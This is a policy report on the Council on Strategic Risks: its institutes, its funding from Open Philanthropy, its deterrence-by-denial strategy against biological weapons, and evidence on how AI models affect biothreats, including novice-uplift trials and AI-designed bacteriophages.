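# The Council on Strategic Risks: its work on biological weapons, AI and converging risks

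## How the Council on Strategic Risks is organised, led and funded

The Council on Strategic Risks is a nonpartisan, nonprofit security policy institute in Washington, DC. Francesco Femia and Caitlin Werrell founded it in 2017 to work on what they call systemic risks to security: climate change, nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and how these dangers worsen one another. Its staff write reports, run workshops and fellowships, and try to persuade officials. Donations fund almost all of this work.

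### From climate security to weapons

The Council grew out of the Center for Climate and Security, which Femia and Werrell started around 2011 and which is now one of the Council's institutes. In *Note from CCS and CSR Co-Founder on Ten Years*, Werrell (2021) wrote that they created both bodies to draw more attention to threats that were "under-appreciated, under-estimated and under-resourced". They began with climate change, which Werrell said had become a top priority for the US government by 2021. With the Council, they widened their scope to nuclear and biological threats, ecological disruption and ethnonationalism.

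Werrell credited the nuclear part to Janne Nolan, an expert on nuclear strategy who had held senior staff posts in the State Department and the Senate. According to the Center for Climate and Security's *A Tribute to Dr. Janne E. Nolan* (2019), she played a major role in founding the Council, and much of its work took inspiration from the Nuclear Security Working Group, a non-partisan network she founded and chaired. She died in 2019, and soon afterwards the Council renamed its weapons institute, the Center on Strategic Weapons, the Janne E. Nolan Center on Strategic Weapons (the Nolan Center).

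The founders' central idea was that these threats should be handled together. Werrell gave the example of climate change, which worsens shortages of food and water. The shortages help drive people from their homes and into conflict, which can feed nationalist politics. She argued that dealing with each link separately risks half-solving the problem and creating new ones. The Council calls these converging risks, meaning risks from different fields that interact so that one makes another more likely or more harmful. An early policy statement, the Center for Climate and Security's *Unprecedented Risks, Unprecedented Foresight* (2019), added that better data analysis, including AI, gives governments more foresight than they used to have, and so a responsibility to prepare for what they can see coming and to prevent what they can. The Council planned to turn this into a strategy and deliver it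 to presidential candidates of both parties.

### Three institutes

The Center for Climate and Security handles climate, and the Nolan Center handles nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Converging Risks Lab (the Lab) handles questions that cut across fields. Cause IQ's *Program areas at The Council on Strategic Risks* describes it as a place where experts from the other institutes work on these questions together. In 2019 the Council called the Lab a program, as some directories still do. In later announcements, the Center for Climate and Security counts it as one of the Council's three institutes, separate from the Nolan Center.

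The Nolan Center runs the program against biological weapons, which are part of its stated remit. Christine Parthemore, who directed the center while also running the whole Council, helped launch the Alliance to End Biological Threats, according to the Milken Institute's *Christine Parthemore*. The Lab's director, Caroline Baxter, is a former Pentagon official who was in charge of force education and training. The Federation of American Scientists' *Director, Converging Risks Lab* lists her current work as AI and national security, along with the effects of AI on human cognition. The Lab also partners with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI.

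People and projects move between the institutes. Yong-Bee Lim wrote about biological risks as a deputy director of the Nolan Center, then became deputy director of the Lab while managing biosecurity projects for the whole Council, according to the Milken Institute's *Yong-Bee Lim*. Ecological security began as an initiative of the Lab, and a Lab deputy director later moved to the climate center to lead that work. An author's post therefore does not reliably show which institute is responsible for a Council paper on biology.

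### Biological weapons and the treaty that bans them

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism, or a toxin from a living thing, used deliberately to harm people, animals or crops. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its member states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire such weapons. It has no inspection system to check compliance, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret program for years after joining. Member states have used a working group to discuss how to strengthen the treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, another Washington nonprofit, presented proposals at the group's fifth session for lowering the risk that states develop or use these weapons, according to its *Reducing State Biological Weapons Risks*.

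The Hertz Foundation lists the Council's Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons Programs as a fully funded position of up to a year. The fellowship's name suggests that it focuses mainly on states. Policy on biological weapons depends a good deal on who the attacker is. A state program has a government's money, laboratories and secrecy behind it, but the government also has territory, alliances and trade to lose, which gives other governments leverage. A terrorist group or a lone individual has far fewer resources and often little that retaliation could threaten.

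### Leadership

Femia and Werrell ran the Council jointly until January 2020, when Parthemore took over. According to the Center for Climate and Security's *Christine Parthemore Chosen as New CEO of the Council on Strategic Risks* (2020), she was a founding board member and had already worked on climate security at another think tank. Her government career was in weapons, as senior adviser to the assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs, whose office managed more than $3 billion a year. Her projects there included helping partner countries with biosecurity and the long effort that led to the removal and destruction of Syria's chemical weapons. The founders became directors of research, and Werrell moved to an advisory role a year later.

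Mallory Stewart, the current chief executive, also worked on eliminating Syria's chemical weapons, as the State Department's lead lawyer on the 2013 US–Russian framework. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Mallory Stewart*, she joined the department's legal office in 2002 and was a deputy assistant secretary from 2015 to 2017, with responsibilities that included the office for chemical and biological weapons. She then worked at Sandia and the National Security Council before serving as assistant secretary for arms control, deterrence and stability from April 2022 to January 2025.

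Stewart joined the Council as executive vice president and then succeeded Parthemore as chief executive, reportedly in January 2026. Her published biographies don't give the month. *Mallory Stewart*, a staff page at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists her as chief executive, as does *America’s Strategic Risks*, the Foreign Policy Association's notice for a talk on September 30, 2026. The handover therefore happened after January 2025 and no later than September 2026, which is consistent with the reported date but doesn't confirm it.

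### The Open Philanthropy grants

Open Philanthropy stands out among the Council's donors. The grantmaker, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, lists six grants to the Council totalling $12,356,072, all under biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | $410,000 | Mentorship and idea generation aimed at preventing the development of biological weapons |
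| November 2020 | $2,050,000 over two years | Policy research and mentorship, both to stop new biological weapons and to deal with countries or groups that have programs to make them |
| September 2022 | $2,898,350 over two years | Biosecurity fellowship program and biosecurity policy work |
| May 2023 | $326,500 | Biosecurity fellowships |
| 2024 | $141,222 | A biosecurity fellowship |
| November 2024 (reported) | $6,530,000 over three years | Biosecurity fellowships and policy, and general operations |

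The second grant more than doubled after it was awarded, with the last change in January 2023. Good Ventures' *Council on Strategic Risks*, a page from the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, still lists the original $780,000, and an Open Philanthropy page lists an interim figure of $880,000. According to Open Philanthropy, the Council was to spend the money on expanding its fellowship program, on research and workshops, and on developing a new policy program. The first grant, whose description survives in a copy on Longterm Wiki's *Council on Strategic Risks*, also paid for recruiting fellows.

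None of the six grant descriptions mentions AI. Only the largest grant, which Open Philanthropy describes as supporting "general operations" as well as biosecurity, could have funded the Lab's work on AI, but the description gives no breakdown. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and no later grant to the Council has been found under the new name.

### Grants against revenue

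Most US nonprofits file a public tax return, the Form 990, each year. The figures below for 2018 to 2023 come from ProPublica's *Council On Strategic Risks*. The 2024 figures come from a directory profile that Longterm Wiki reproduces. The profile also lists 29 staff.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $755,018 | $379,108 |
| 2019 | $897,013 | $593,159 |
| 2020 | $2,323,556 | $1,199,030 |
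| 2021 | $4,326,697 | $2,176,627 |
| 2022 | $4,950,222 | $3,319,492 |
| 2023 | $3,742,950 | $5,267,060 |
| 2024 | $6,468,877 | $5,418,668 |

A nonprofit may record a multi-year grant as revenue all at once and spend it later, which probably explains part of the Council's swing from a surplus of $1.6 million in 2022 to a deficit of $1.5 million in 2023. Comparing grants with revenue over several years is therefore fairer. The four grants from March 2020 to May 2023 total $5,684,850, about 37 percent of the $15.3 million the Council took in from 2020 through 2023. The current grant, spread evenly over its three years, comes to nearly $2.2 million a year, equal to 40 percent of what the Council spent in 2024.

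On this reckoning, Open Philanthropy supplies a large minority of the Council's budget, though a single year can look quite different. According to the AI-written summary in Impala's *THE COUNCIL ON STRATEGIC RISKS*, an entry in a database for fundraisers, no funder provides half or more of the revenue. The same entry lists one 2024 grant of more than $6.7 million, which is more than the Council's whole revenue for that year. The directory profile attributes $6.7 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which holds and passes on money for other donors. This may well be Open Philanthropy's money, since Open Philanthropy's two 2024 grants total $6.67 million, but no document confirms the link.

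Other donors mostly fund work on other subjects. The MacArthur Foundation made three grants totalling $998,592 between 2018 and 2021, for work on nuclear energy policy, nuclear-armed cruise missiles, and the overlap between climate and nuclear affairs. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Council on Strategic Risks* lists two grants, without amounts, for work on the future of arms control (2020) and on how to verify that satellites carry no nuclear weapons (December 2025). Grantable's *The Council on Strategic Risks*, which compiles funders' tax filings, counts $2.4 million from eleven donors between 2020 and 2025, but omits Open Philanthropy, whose six grants are worth about five times as much. It therefore wrongly ranks the V. Kann Rasmussen Foundation first, with $825,000 for ecological security.

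Even so, much of the Council's income is not attributed to a named donor. Subtracting Open Philanthropy's grants, MacArthur's and all of Grantable's from the revenue for 2020 to 2023 leaves roughly $6 million. Carnegie's 2020 grant accounts for some of that, and the rest came from donors outside these lists, so it is a little uncertain how much the Council depends on one funder.

### What one large funder could change

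A donor can shape a think tank without giving instructions. Staff whose salaries come from one grant need the next one, so they propose the kind of work the funder has paid for before. Subjects without a funder lose staff, and criticising the funder's views becomes risky. The Council is exposed to this pressure because it spends most of its money on staff. Salaries below executive level made up 60 percent of its spending in 2023, having grown more than tenfold in three years, from $296,426 to $3,160,331. If its largest donor left, the Council would probably have to let staff go.

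There is fairly good evidence that Open Philanthropy's money increased the Council's biological work, which seems unlikely to have reached its present size without it. The Council's revenue rose by $1.43 million in 2020, and Open Philanthropy's two grants that year come to $1.19 million, counting the second at its original figure. The second grant also paid expressly for a new policy program.

There is much less evidence that the money changed the Council's direction. Its weapons institute already covered biological weapons in February 2019, a year before the first grant, and Parthemore had worked on biosecurity at the Pentagon before the Council existed. A funder that wanted people to work on preventing bioweapons would have found them there. The climate and nuclear work has kept its own donors. Carnegie made its grant for the satellite project, which has little to do with pandemics, a year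 after Open Philanthropy's largest award.

The grant descriptions and tax filings contain no evidence that Open Philanthropy altered a conclusion the Council reached, though such documents would be unlikely to show it. Open Philanthropy more plausibly has influence through its choice of grantees, because it funds groups that already share its priorities and those groups then grow faster than others. If the Council had publicly opposed something its largest donor favours, that would be better evidence of independence than any of these figures. If the current grant did begin in November 2024, it runs out in late 2027, and Stewart will be responsible for renewing it or replacing about $2.2 million a year.

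## The program to end bioweapons threats and its strategy of deterrence by denial

The Council's biosecurity grants support a program that aims to make biological weapons obsolete. Its main strategy is deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. Deterrence by punishment, the more familiar kind, relies on the threat of retaliation. The Council developed its version of denial between 2019 and 2021, first in two workshops with Sandia National Laboratories, a national security laboratory of the US Department of Energy, and then in an article by Parthemore and Andy Weber. Weber, a senior fellow at the Council, spent more than five years running the Pentagon office where Parthemore had been a senior adviser.

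### The 2019 workshop

The first workshop took place on August 27, 2019. The 33 listed participants included ten people from Sandia and three from the Council. Among the others were Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, Robert Kadlec, then the senior health department official for emergency preparedness, and people from the Pentagon and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Andrew Snyder-Beattie attended from Open Philanthropy, which made its first grant to the Council seven months later.

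Singh, Parthemore and Weber (2020), in *A Summary of Workshop Discussions*, recorded what people said without naming the speakers. They stressed that the meeting was not supposed to reach a consensus, so most of the document is a record of views that somebody in the room held. It includes this comparison of attackers:

| | Terrorist group | Rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Mass casualties | Military or strategic gain |
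| Appeal of a biological weapon | Capacity for mass destruction | Stealth, and an uncertain response from the victim |
| Likely attack | Aimed at a large population | Smaller, to stay below the victim's red lines |
| Technical level | Simple to modest | Sophisticated |
| What might deter it | A plausible defense, since there is nothing to threaten in return | Policies, red lines and norms, and a plausible defense |

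Denial is appealing largely because a plausible defense is the only deterrent in both columns. Many participants worried most about states, because a state could act through proxies or make an attack look like a natural outbreak. One participant compared a slow, strategic attack to the synthetic opioid crisis, in which drugs made mostly abroad kill many Americans but the public reaction is fairly muted.

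The proposals centred on medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs and diagnostics. Participants wanted faster ways to develop, test and produce them, and more open sharing of biological data. One idea was for the government to host production facilities that would do experimental or commercial work in normal times and switch to making countermeasures in an emergency. Participants warned that the government had paid for such capacity before, including for influenza vaccine, and that several of the facilities had since closed or passed to foreign owners.

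Participants discussed AI mainly as a useful tool. Many were excited about using it to find countermeasures, especially drugs that work against a broad range of viruses or bacteria, and someone suggested using it to tell natural outbreaks from attacks. The organisers were more guarded in their conclusions and listed AI among the technologies that could combine with biotechnology to create new risks.

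They also called for a "moon-shot" initiative, a national mission bold enough to unite government and industry and justify the spending, but gave it no budget or deadline. More concretely, they recommended recruiting far more people from industry and universities, planning how to explain the threat to officials and the public, and limiting the next workshop to man-made threats. They reasoned that because natural outbreaks are always present, they tend to take over the discussion.

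### Lessons from COVID-19

Sandia Lab News' *Can the U.S. make bioweapons obsolete?* (2020) announced the first report in March 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading around the world. This natural outbreak dominated the next workshop, which the Council and Sandia held by video that August. They invited people who were running parts of the pandemic response.

The resulting report, *Critical steps in preventing future pandemics* (2021), by the Council on Strategic Risks and Sandia National Laboratories, makes five recommendations. Government, industry and universities should keep cooperating as they did in the crisis. They should detect threats earlier, and produce and distribute countermeasures faster. The country needs a healthy biological manufacturing base. It also needs better coordination and more spare capacity, which might make a major reorganisation of government unnecessary.

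These recommendations come from people describing their own work during a pandemic, before its results could be known. They still mark a change in the Council's position. In 2019 the organisers asked whether biological weapons could become obsolete, but in the press release for the new report (YubaNet, 2021), Weber said that stopping outbreaks from causing mass harm "is possible even today".

### The case for denial

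Parthemore and Weber (2021) built a strategy on this confidence in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*. They argue that attackers weigh what they expect to gain, and that early warning and fast medical countermeasures reduce that gain. They conclude that an adversary who can see that a country is ready will be less inclined to attack it, or to develop the weapons at all.

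Early warning means detecting an outbreak or attack soon enough to limit its harm. Parthemore and Weber wanted continuous genetic sequencing of samples, for instance from wastewater around military bases and large cities, to detect a pathogen before people fall ill. Once scientists have its genetic sequence, they can start developing tests and vaccines. South Korea developed one COVID-19 test in two weeks. In the United States, one vaccine candidate was ready for clinical trials in just over a month, and discovery, testing and approval took about 11 months instead of the usual ten years or more. Parthemore and Weber credited platform technologies such as mRNA, which let manufacturers use much the same production process for vaccines against different diseases.

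The Pentagon already prepared its forces to keep fighting after a biological attack. Parthemore and Weber wanted it to make deterrence the stated purpose of this work. They had a precedent in Able Response, a series of exercises the United States and South Korea held between 2011 and 2015 to practise for a North Korean biological attack. The exercises were meant partly to make North Korea doubt that an attack would be worth launching.

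They said the strategy needed no significant new programs but would require the government to reverse recent cuts, including one of nearly 45 percent to the Pentagon's main program for reducing biological threats with partner countries. They also asked the United States to stop using nuclear weapons to deter biological attacks, which they considered risky and less likely to work than denial.

### The trouble with punishment

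Unlike punishment, denial doesn't depend on establishing who carried out an attack (attribution), because a vaccine works the same way whoever released the pathogen. Some of the 2019 participants thought that a fast, effective response might deter attacks even if attribution stayed weak, while others considered attribution essential against states and their proxies.

Even a victim that knows who attacked it may struggle to respond, as Amanda Moodie Muldowney, a specialist in weapons treaties, explained in an essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024). The United States and most other countries have ruled out retaliating with biological weapons, and most have never announced what they would do instead, so a potential attacker may underestimate the penalty. A victim may also keep quiet about an attack to avoid revealing weaknesses in its health system. The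 UN Security Council is unlikely to act against a permanent member or its close ally, as Russia showed by repeatedly vetoing measures over Syria's chemical attacks.

Nuclear-armed attackers are even harder to threaten. Al Mauroni and Glenn Cross argued in 2025 that China's nuclear arsenal makes American threats of retaliation less credible in a fast-moving regional war, according to *Biosecurity 2026*, a reading list for a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (Graham, Keay and colleagues, 2026). Denial would be more useful in such a case.

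Parthemore and Weber still saw a role for punishment. In discussing anthrax, they argued that both the risk of retaliation and the prospect of failure should discourage an attack.

### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate how denial is supposed to work. Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the attacker, an attempt has a 60 percent chance of success, and the attacker gives up 20 in making it. The expected value of an attempt is 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40, so a calculating attacker goes ahead. If defenses cut the chance of success to 15 percent, the expected value falls to 0.15 × 100 − 20 = −5, and the attacker is better off doing nothing.

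The table adds three illustrative variations.

| Situation | Chance of success | Value of success | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defenses | 60% | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Strong defenses | 15% | 100 | 20 | −5 |
| Half-built defenses | 30% | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Defenses that limit the damage | 60% | 30 | 20 | −2 |
| Strong defenses, weapon already built | 15% | 100 | 5 | 10 |

Incomplete defenses save lives but don't deter, because in this example an attack's chance of success has to fall below 20 percent before the attacker no longer finds it worthwhile. Defenses can also deter by limiting the damage, which is probably more realistic for disease, since tests and vaccines mostly come into use after people have started to fall ill.

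The last row shows a limit of the strategy. An attacker who already has the weapon has spent most of the money, and only the remaining cost affects the decision to use it. Even against strong defenses, the attacker can then expect a small gain, so deterrence also requires some threat of punishment. If the attacker expects a 25 percent chance of being caught and punished, a penalty above 40 is enough, compared with one above 160 when defenses are weak and the weapon is not yet built. Denial seems to work best against states that are still deciding whether to start a program, and alongside punishment against those that already have one.

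### Whether attackers calculate

The example assumes that attackers weigh gains against costs, which some don't. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane argue that groups outside government may have apocalyptic goals, and that the best approach is to keep the means of mass harm out of their reach. Some participants in the 2019 workshop made a similar point about attackers who are desperate or not fully logical.

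Most terrorists probably need little deterring from using biological weapons. *Biosecurity 2026*, the summary of the Livermore workshop (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026), reports that participants saw almost no terrorist groups that intended to use them. Terrorists usually want a dramatic attack that they can claim, and an outbreak is slow to notice and hard to trace. A study that Graham and colleagues describe found 33 biological attacks by terrorists between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in total. The small apocalyptic groups that might want such a weapon generally lack the resources to develop it. The prospect of failure might not deter them, but defenses would still reduce the deaths if one of them succeeded.

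The premise holds up better for states, but denial can also achieve less with them. According to the summary by Graham and colleagues, Cross and Seth Carus concluded in 2025 that fears of a coming biological arms race are overstated, because states have struggled to find effective military uses for these weapons and are damaged politically by being associated with them. This suggests that governments do weigh the gains, and that most have decided against the weapons without being deterred by American defenses. That leaves a handful of "persistent problem actors". Cross and Carus mention US concerns about Russian and North Korean weapons programs, and about whether Iran and China comply with the treaty.

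A defender of denial can accept all of this. Cross and Carus recommend concentrating intelligence and defenses on the few capable and motivated states, and a strategy that changed the mind of even one of them would be worth having. But some of these states are probably past the stage where denial works best. The Livermore participants thought that Russia and North Korea likely have significant stockpiles, and that North Korea likely intends to use its stockpile in a large war to make up for its military inferiority. A regime fighting for survival may value success so highly that it finds even a 15 percent chance attractive.

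According to Buchanan and colleagues, the near absence of biological attacks "has no good explanation". They list several possible explanations, including a stronger taboo than people assume and the greater promise of other weapons, and they judge that deterrence in biology "seems to operate weakly". Neither the Council nor its critics can therefore use the lack of attacks to show whether denial works.

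### How much defenses can take away

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, made the most direct attack on the Council's strategy in her essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which cites Parthemore and Weber by name. She argued that a credible defense needs at least five things:

- surveillance that quickly detects and identifies a pathogen
- a public health system that can cope with a long emergency
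- a drug industry that can develop countermeasures quickly and adapt them to the pathogen
- good communication and coordination at every level of government
- support from the public

In her view, COVID-19 showed that the United States lacked all of them. The virus spread before the authorities had a clear picture of it, official advice kept changing, and many people refused vaccines and masks. She added that BioWatch, a network of air sensors that the government set up after the September 11 attacks, still produced false alarms after two decades. Officials preparing for bird flu said they could have 125 million vaccine doses within 130 days, enough to protect fewer than 63 million people because each person needs two.

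Her comparison with missile defense explains why these failures are hard to fix. The Pentagon can run a missile shield on its own, but a defense against disease also needs hospitals, state governors and millions of cooperative citizens, and an enemy can exploit a weakness in any of them. The Livermore participants also said that a pathogen copies itself and spreads, while people have to make countermeasures and give them to one patient at a time.

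Parthemore and Weber argued that poor execution during the pandemic should not hide how powerful the new tools were, and they blamed much of the failure on politics. Their point about the technology is fair. The Livermore participants agreed in 2026 that most of the technology for a robust defense now exists, though nobody has assembled it into a working system. But an adversary looks at the whole country, including its politics. More than 650,000 Americans died in under two years, by the figure Parthemore and Weber cite, despite the fastest vaccine program in history.

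Political support for deterrence by denial has since weakened. In August 2025 the US health department ended 22 investments in mRNA vaccines, having concluded that they fail to protect against upper respiratory infections. Parthemore and Weber had used mRNA as their main example of the technology that makes denial possible. Buchanan and colleagues report that several biosecurity institutions have been stood down, including the coordinating function in the White House, and that many experts consider the country more vulnerable than ever. Funding has tended to rise after each crisis and fall once the fear fades, so a state planning a weapons program over ten years could wait for the next decline.

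Denial looks more practical against a known disease or for a limited group. The government holds enough smallpox vaccine for every American, so an attacker has less to gain from using smallpox. Commanders can vaccinate troops, give them preventive drugs and keep them on base, as Parthemore and Weber proposed, with fewer problems of consent than among the public. Protecting a whole population against an unfamiliar, contagious pathogen is much harder, and the case for denial is weakest there.

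### What adversaries see

Deterrence depends on what an adversary believes, so the Council wants readiness to be visible. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this could backfire. If a government announces that it is ready and plainly isn't, it draws attention to its weakness. Worse, its defensive research may look like a weapons program, because the two use much of the same science. The United States started its program during the Second World War partly out of fear of a German one, which did not exist because Hitler had banned such weapons. For years, Russia has portrayed American-funded laboratories in former Soviet states as cover for weapons work, and a deterrence strategy run by the Pentagon would give it more material to support that claim.

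Talking about the threat of biological weapons can also attract interest in them. She quotes a 1999 memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that the group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy the weapons were to make.

Her alternative is dissuasion, which means convincing governments and groups that a weapons program would cost far more than it could return. In the worked example, raising the weapon's expected cost from 20 to 70 leaves the attacker with a value of −10, even against weak defenses. Past programs support her argument. Iraq spent two decades and a great deal of money for meager results. The American program ran for 27 years, cost about $700 million and produced only a small arsenal. She would publicize these failures and add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, since even imperfect inspections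 can disrupt a secret program. Dissuasion depends on biological weapons remaining difficult to develop, and AI might make them easier.

The two strategies are more alike than she suggests. She also wants better detection and response, but under a civilian health agency and for the sake of public health. Parthemore and Weber said denial would be credible only if the country was politically united, and asked leaders to fund the programs that would back up their claims. A government could improve its defenses and also publicize how hard the weapons are to build.

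The Council and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagree about who should be in charge, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has the better case. Civilian doctors and health departments will usually be the first to see an outbreak, whatever its cause, and a response run by a health agency looks less like a weapons program. The Livermore participants also thought that national security institutions should not take the main responsibility for public health. The Council's best reply is that joint exercises such as Able Response let an adversary see the response itself, which is more convincing than an announcement and reveals less about laboratories. The participants in 2026 also agreed with the Council that strong public health systems help deter attacks by reducing what an attacker could gain, but said that policy and funding have barely caught up with the idea.

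### The fellowships

The Council's bioweapons fellowship, which lasts up to a year, trains people to work on preventing biological weapons and reducing other biosecurity risks. It is open to early- and mid-career professionals, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Biosecurity Resources and Opportunities*, and fellows don't have to move to Washington. They produce independent research and analysis on these problems for policymakers.

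A shorter program, the Mid-Career Biodefense Bootcamp, combines a virtual course and networking with two days of in-person training. The notice for this year's round, *Fellowship, Mid-Career Biodefense Bootcamp (2026)*, invited people with backgrounds in fields such as national security, global health and international relations to apply by April 24. Both programs bring new people into biodefense. The organisers of the 2019 workshop had recommended this, though they wanted recruits from industry and universities above all.

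## AI-linked biological threats and the Council's biodefense recommendations

The Council appears to have published little on how AI affects biological weapons. Searches by topic and by the names of leading staff found no report, briefer or testimony devoted to the subject, though the Council's website may have one. The closest match is the 2019 workshop report, which discusses AI briefly.

Yong-Bee Lim, once deputy director of both the Lab and the Nolan Center, later joined the Federation of American Scientists, according to his staff page there. He was on its Global Risk team, which produced *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), a summary of a roundtable held with the Future of Life Institute in June 2025. The findings are the Federation's, and the Council does not appear to have adopted them.

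### The Council's biodefense work in 2025

The Council's recent work on biology has mostly concerned budgets, early warning and manufacturing. *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025), a newsletter about groups working on catastrophic biological risks, lists three Council projects.

The first is the Council's September 2025 analysis of the President's budget request for fiscal year 2026. A budget request is only a proposal, since Congress decides what the government spends. The Council called its analysis "initial" and based it on the short summaries that accompany the request. It had earlier charted federal spending in its *Biodefense Budget Breakdown* (2023), where it praised a requirement for annual exercises on biological risks and the start of a move toward "pathogen-agnostic" approaches, which work without knowing which organism to look for.

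The second project is the Global Biosecurity Accelerator, through which the Council hosted its first mid-career international fellows. The Council's partner, the microbiology institute of the German armed forces, also ran the Berlin Biosecurity Dialogue with it, a meeting on new capabilities for early warning. Susanne Riegraf, deputy to the German government's commissioner for disarmament and arms control, opened the meeting with remarks on deterring biological weapons.

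The third was an event on weak points in supply chains and the use of biomanufacturing, which the Council coordinated with the new BIOtech Caucus in the House of Representatives. Representative Chrissy Houlahan gave the closing remarks. The event took up one of the 2021 workshop recommendations, a healthy biological manufacturing base, and the worry behind that recommendation has grown. The Center for Global Security Research (2026), which ran the Livermore workshop, reports that China and the United States both have strong biotechnology capacities, but that the United States, unlike China, has no evident strategy for using them.

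It is unclear what the Council recommended in any of these, because the newsletter lists the audiences (budget-watchers, German and other foreign specialists, members of Congress) but no specific proposals or official responses. The most recent detailed recommendations that can safely be credited to people at the Council are those Parthemore and Weber made in 2021.

Funding since then has been mixed. The 2026 request set aside $50 million for a planned Biothreat Radar, according to an update from the nonprofit SecureBio in the same newsletter. But ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* asks for $3.3 billion for the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, the federal agency that prepares for health emergencies, which is $355 million less than Congress enacted for 2026. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that the same agency estimates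 it needs $33.2 billion over three years for the office that develops and buys medical countermeasures. At 2026 levels, that office would get $5.3 billion, about a sixth as much. Nothing connects the Council's analysis to any of these figures.

### What AI changes in the arithmetic of denial

AI could affect a strategy of denial in three ways. It may help less skilled attackers, help someone design an agent that existing defenses don't recognise, and speed up detection and treatment. The rows below use the invented numbers from the earlier example to distinguish these effects, starting with the case of strong defenses.

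| What AI changes | Chance of success | Value of success | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 100 | 20 | −5 |
| The attempt becomes cheaper | 15% | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| It becomes cheaper, and the agent gets past some defenses | 30% | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| The same, but a faster response limits the damage | 30% | 30 | 10 | −1 |

An attack stops being worthwhile when its chance of success falls below its cost divided by its value. Halving the cost therefore halves the chance of success that defenders can tolerate, from 20 percent to 10. Defenses that were good enough before AI now fail to deter attacks, even though they stop as many as they used to.

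Defenders can make up the difference by limiting the damage an attack does. To deter the attacker, they must cut the value of success from 100 to below 67 in the second row and below 33 in the third. They can also add punishment. If the attacker has a 25 percent chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 20 in the second row and 80 in the third. How much defenders would have to make up depends on how far AI really lowers the cost of an attack and raises its chance of success, and there is now some experimental evidence on this.

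### Help for less skilled attackers

Uplift is the ability an AI system gives someone beyond what they could do without it. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel housed at the Atlantic Council think tank, treats uplift as established in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026). The Commission writes that in controlled trials, people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier model. It gives no figures and names no trial.

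Two trials from February 2026 reported quite different figures. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biological problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had language models and the rest had only the internet. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without them (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

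The other trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), took place in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models. They registered their plan in advance and used blinding to keep their own expectations from affecting the results. In the internet-only group, 6.6 percent completed all the core procedures, and the group with models did not do measurably better (P = 0.759). Pooling the individual tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval around that estimate runs from 0.74, which would mean AI was a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

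If the two groups were about the same size, 6.6 percent is five people. With so few successes, the trial can't distinguish no effect from a moderate one. It is still the more relevant of the two for deterrence, because an attacker has to make something, and much laboratory skill comes from practice that a written answer can't replace. The most natural reading is that in mid-2025 AI made the thinking much easier for a novice and the lab work only a little easier, if at all. The example, which halves the total cost, would have been too pessimistic for that year.

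That may no longer be the case. The models in the laboratory trial are well over a year old, and their successors are far more capable. The Commission says that newer generations closed the gap in planning within months. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be more informative than another round of computer-based tests.

Some people are already trying to get this kind of help. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites five cases, disclosed by the AI company Anthropic, in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude model for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases don't show how many of the users meant harm or could have carried it out.

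Uplift from AI probably matters less for states, which can hire experts. According to the Center for Global Security Research's summary of Cross and Carus, states have also struggled to find an effective military use for these weapons, and a chatbot would not solve that problem. Small groups and individuals who lacked the skill gain the most. They are also the attackers least likely to weigh the benefits of an attack against its consequences, so AI adds to the threat where deterrence of any kind is weakest.

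### Agents that defenses don't recognise

In the summer of 2026, *Science* published an experiment by Stanford scientists who had used AI to design complete viral genomes. Peter Weber reports in *Scientists unveil first AI-designed virus* (2026) that they made 16 new viruses. All are bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Pappas adds in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that the new viruses are more than 90 percent similar to known ones and dangerous only to the bacterium *E. coli*. They could be useful against antibiotic-resistant infections.

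The developers had kept viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data. This seems to have worked so far. *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, an article by two engineers that the vaccine alliance Gavi reprinted, notes that Evo 2, one of the models used, performed poorly on proteins from viruses that infect humans. But the precaution was voluntary, and the model is open source, so others can train it further. Pappas reports that some already have, for other tasks.

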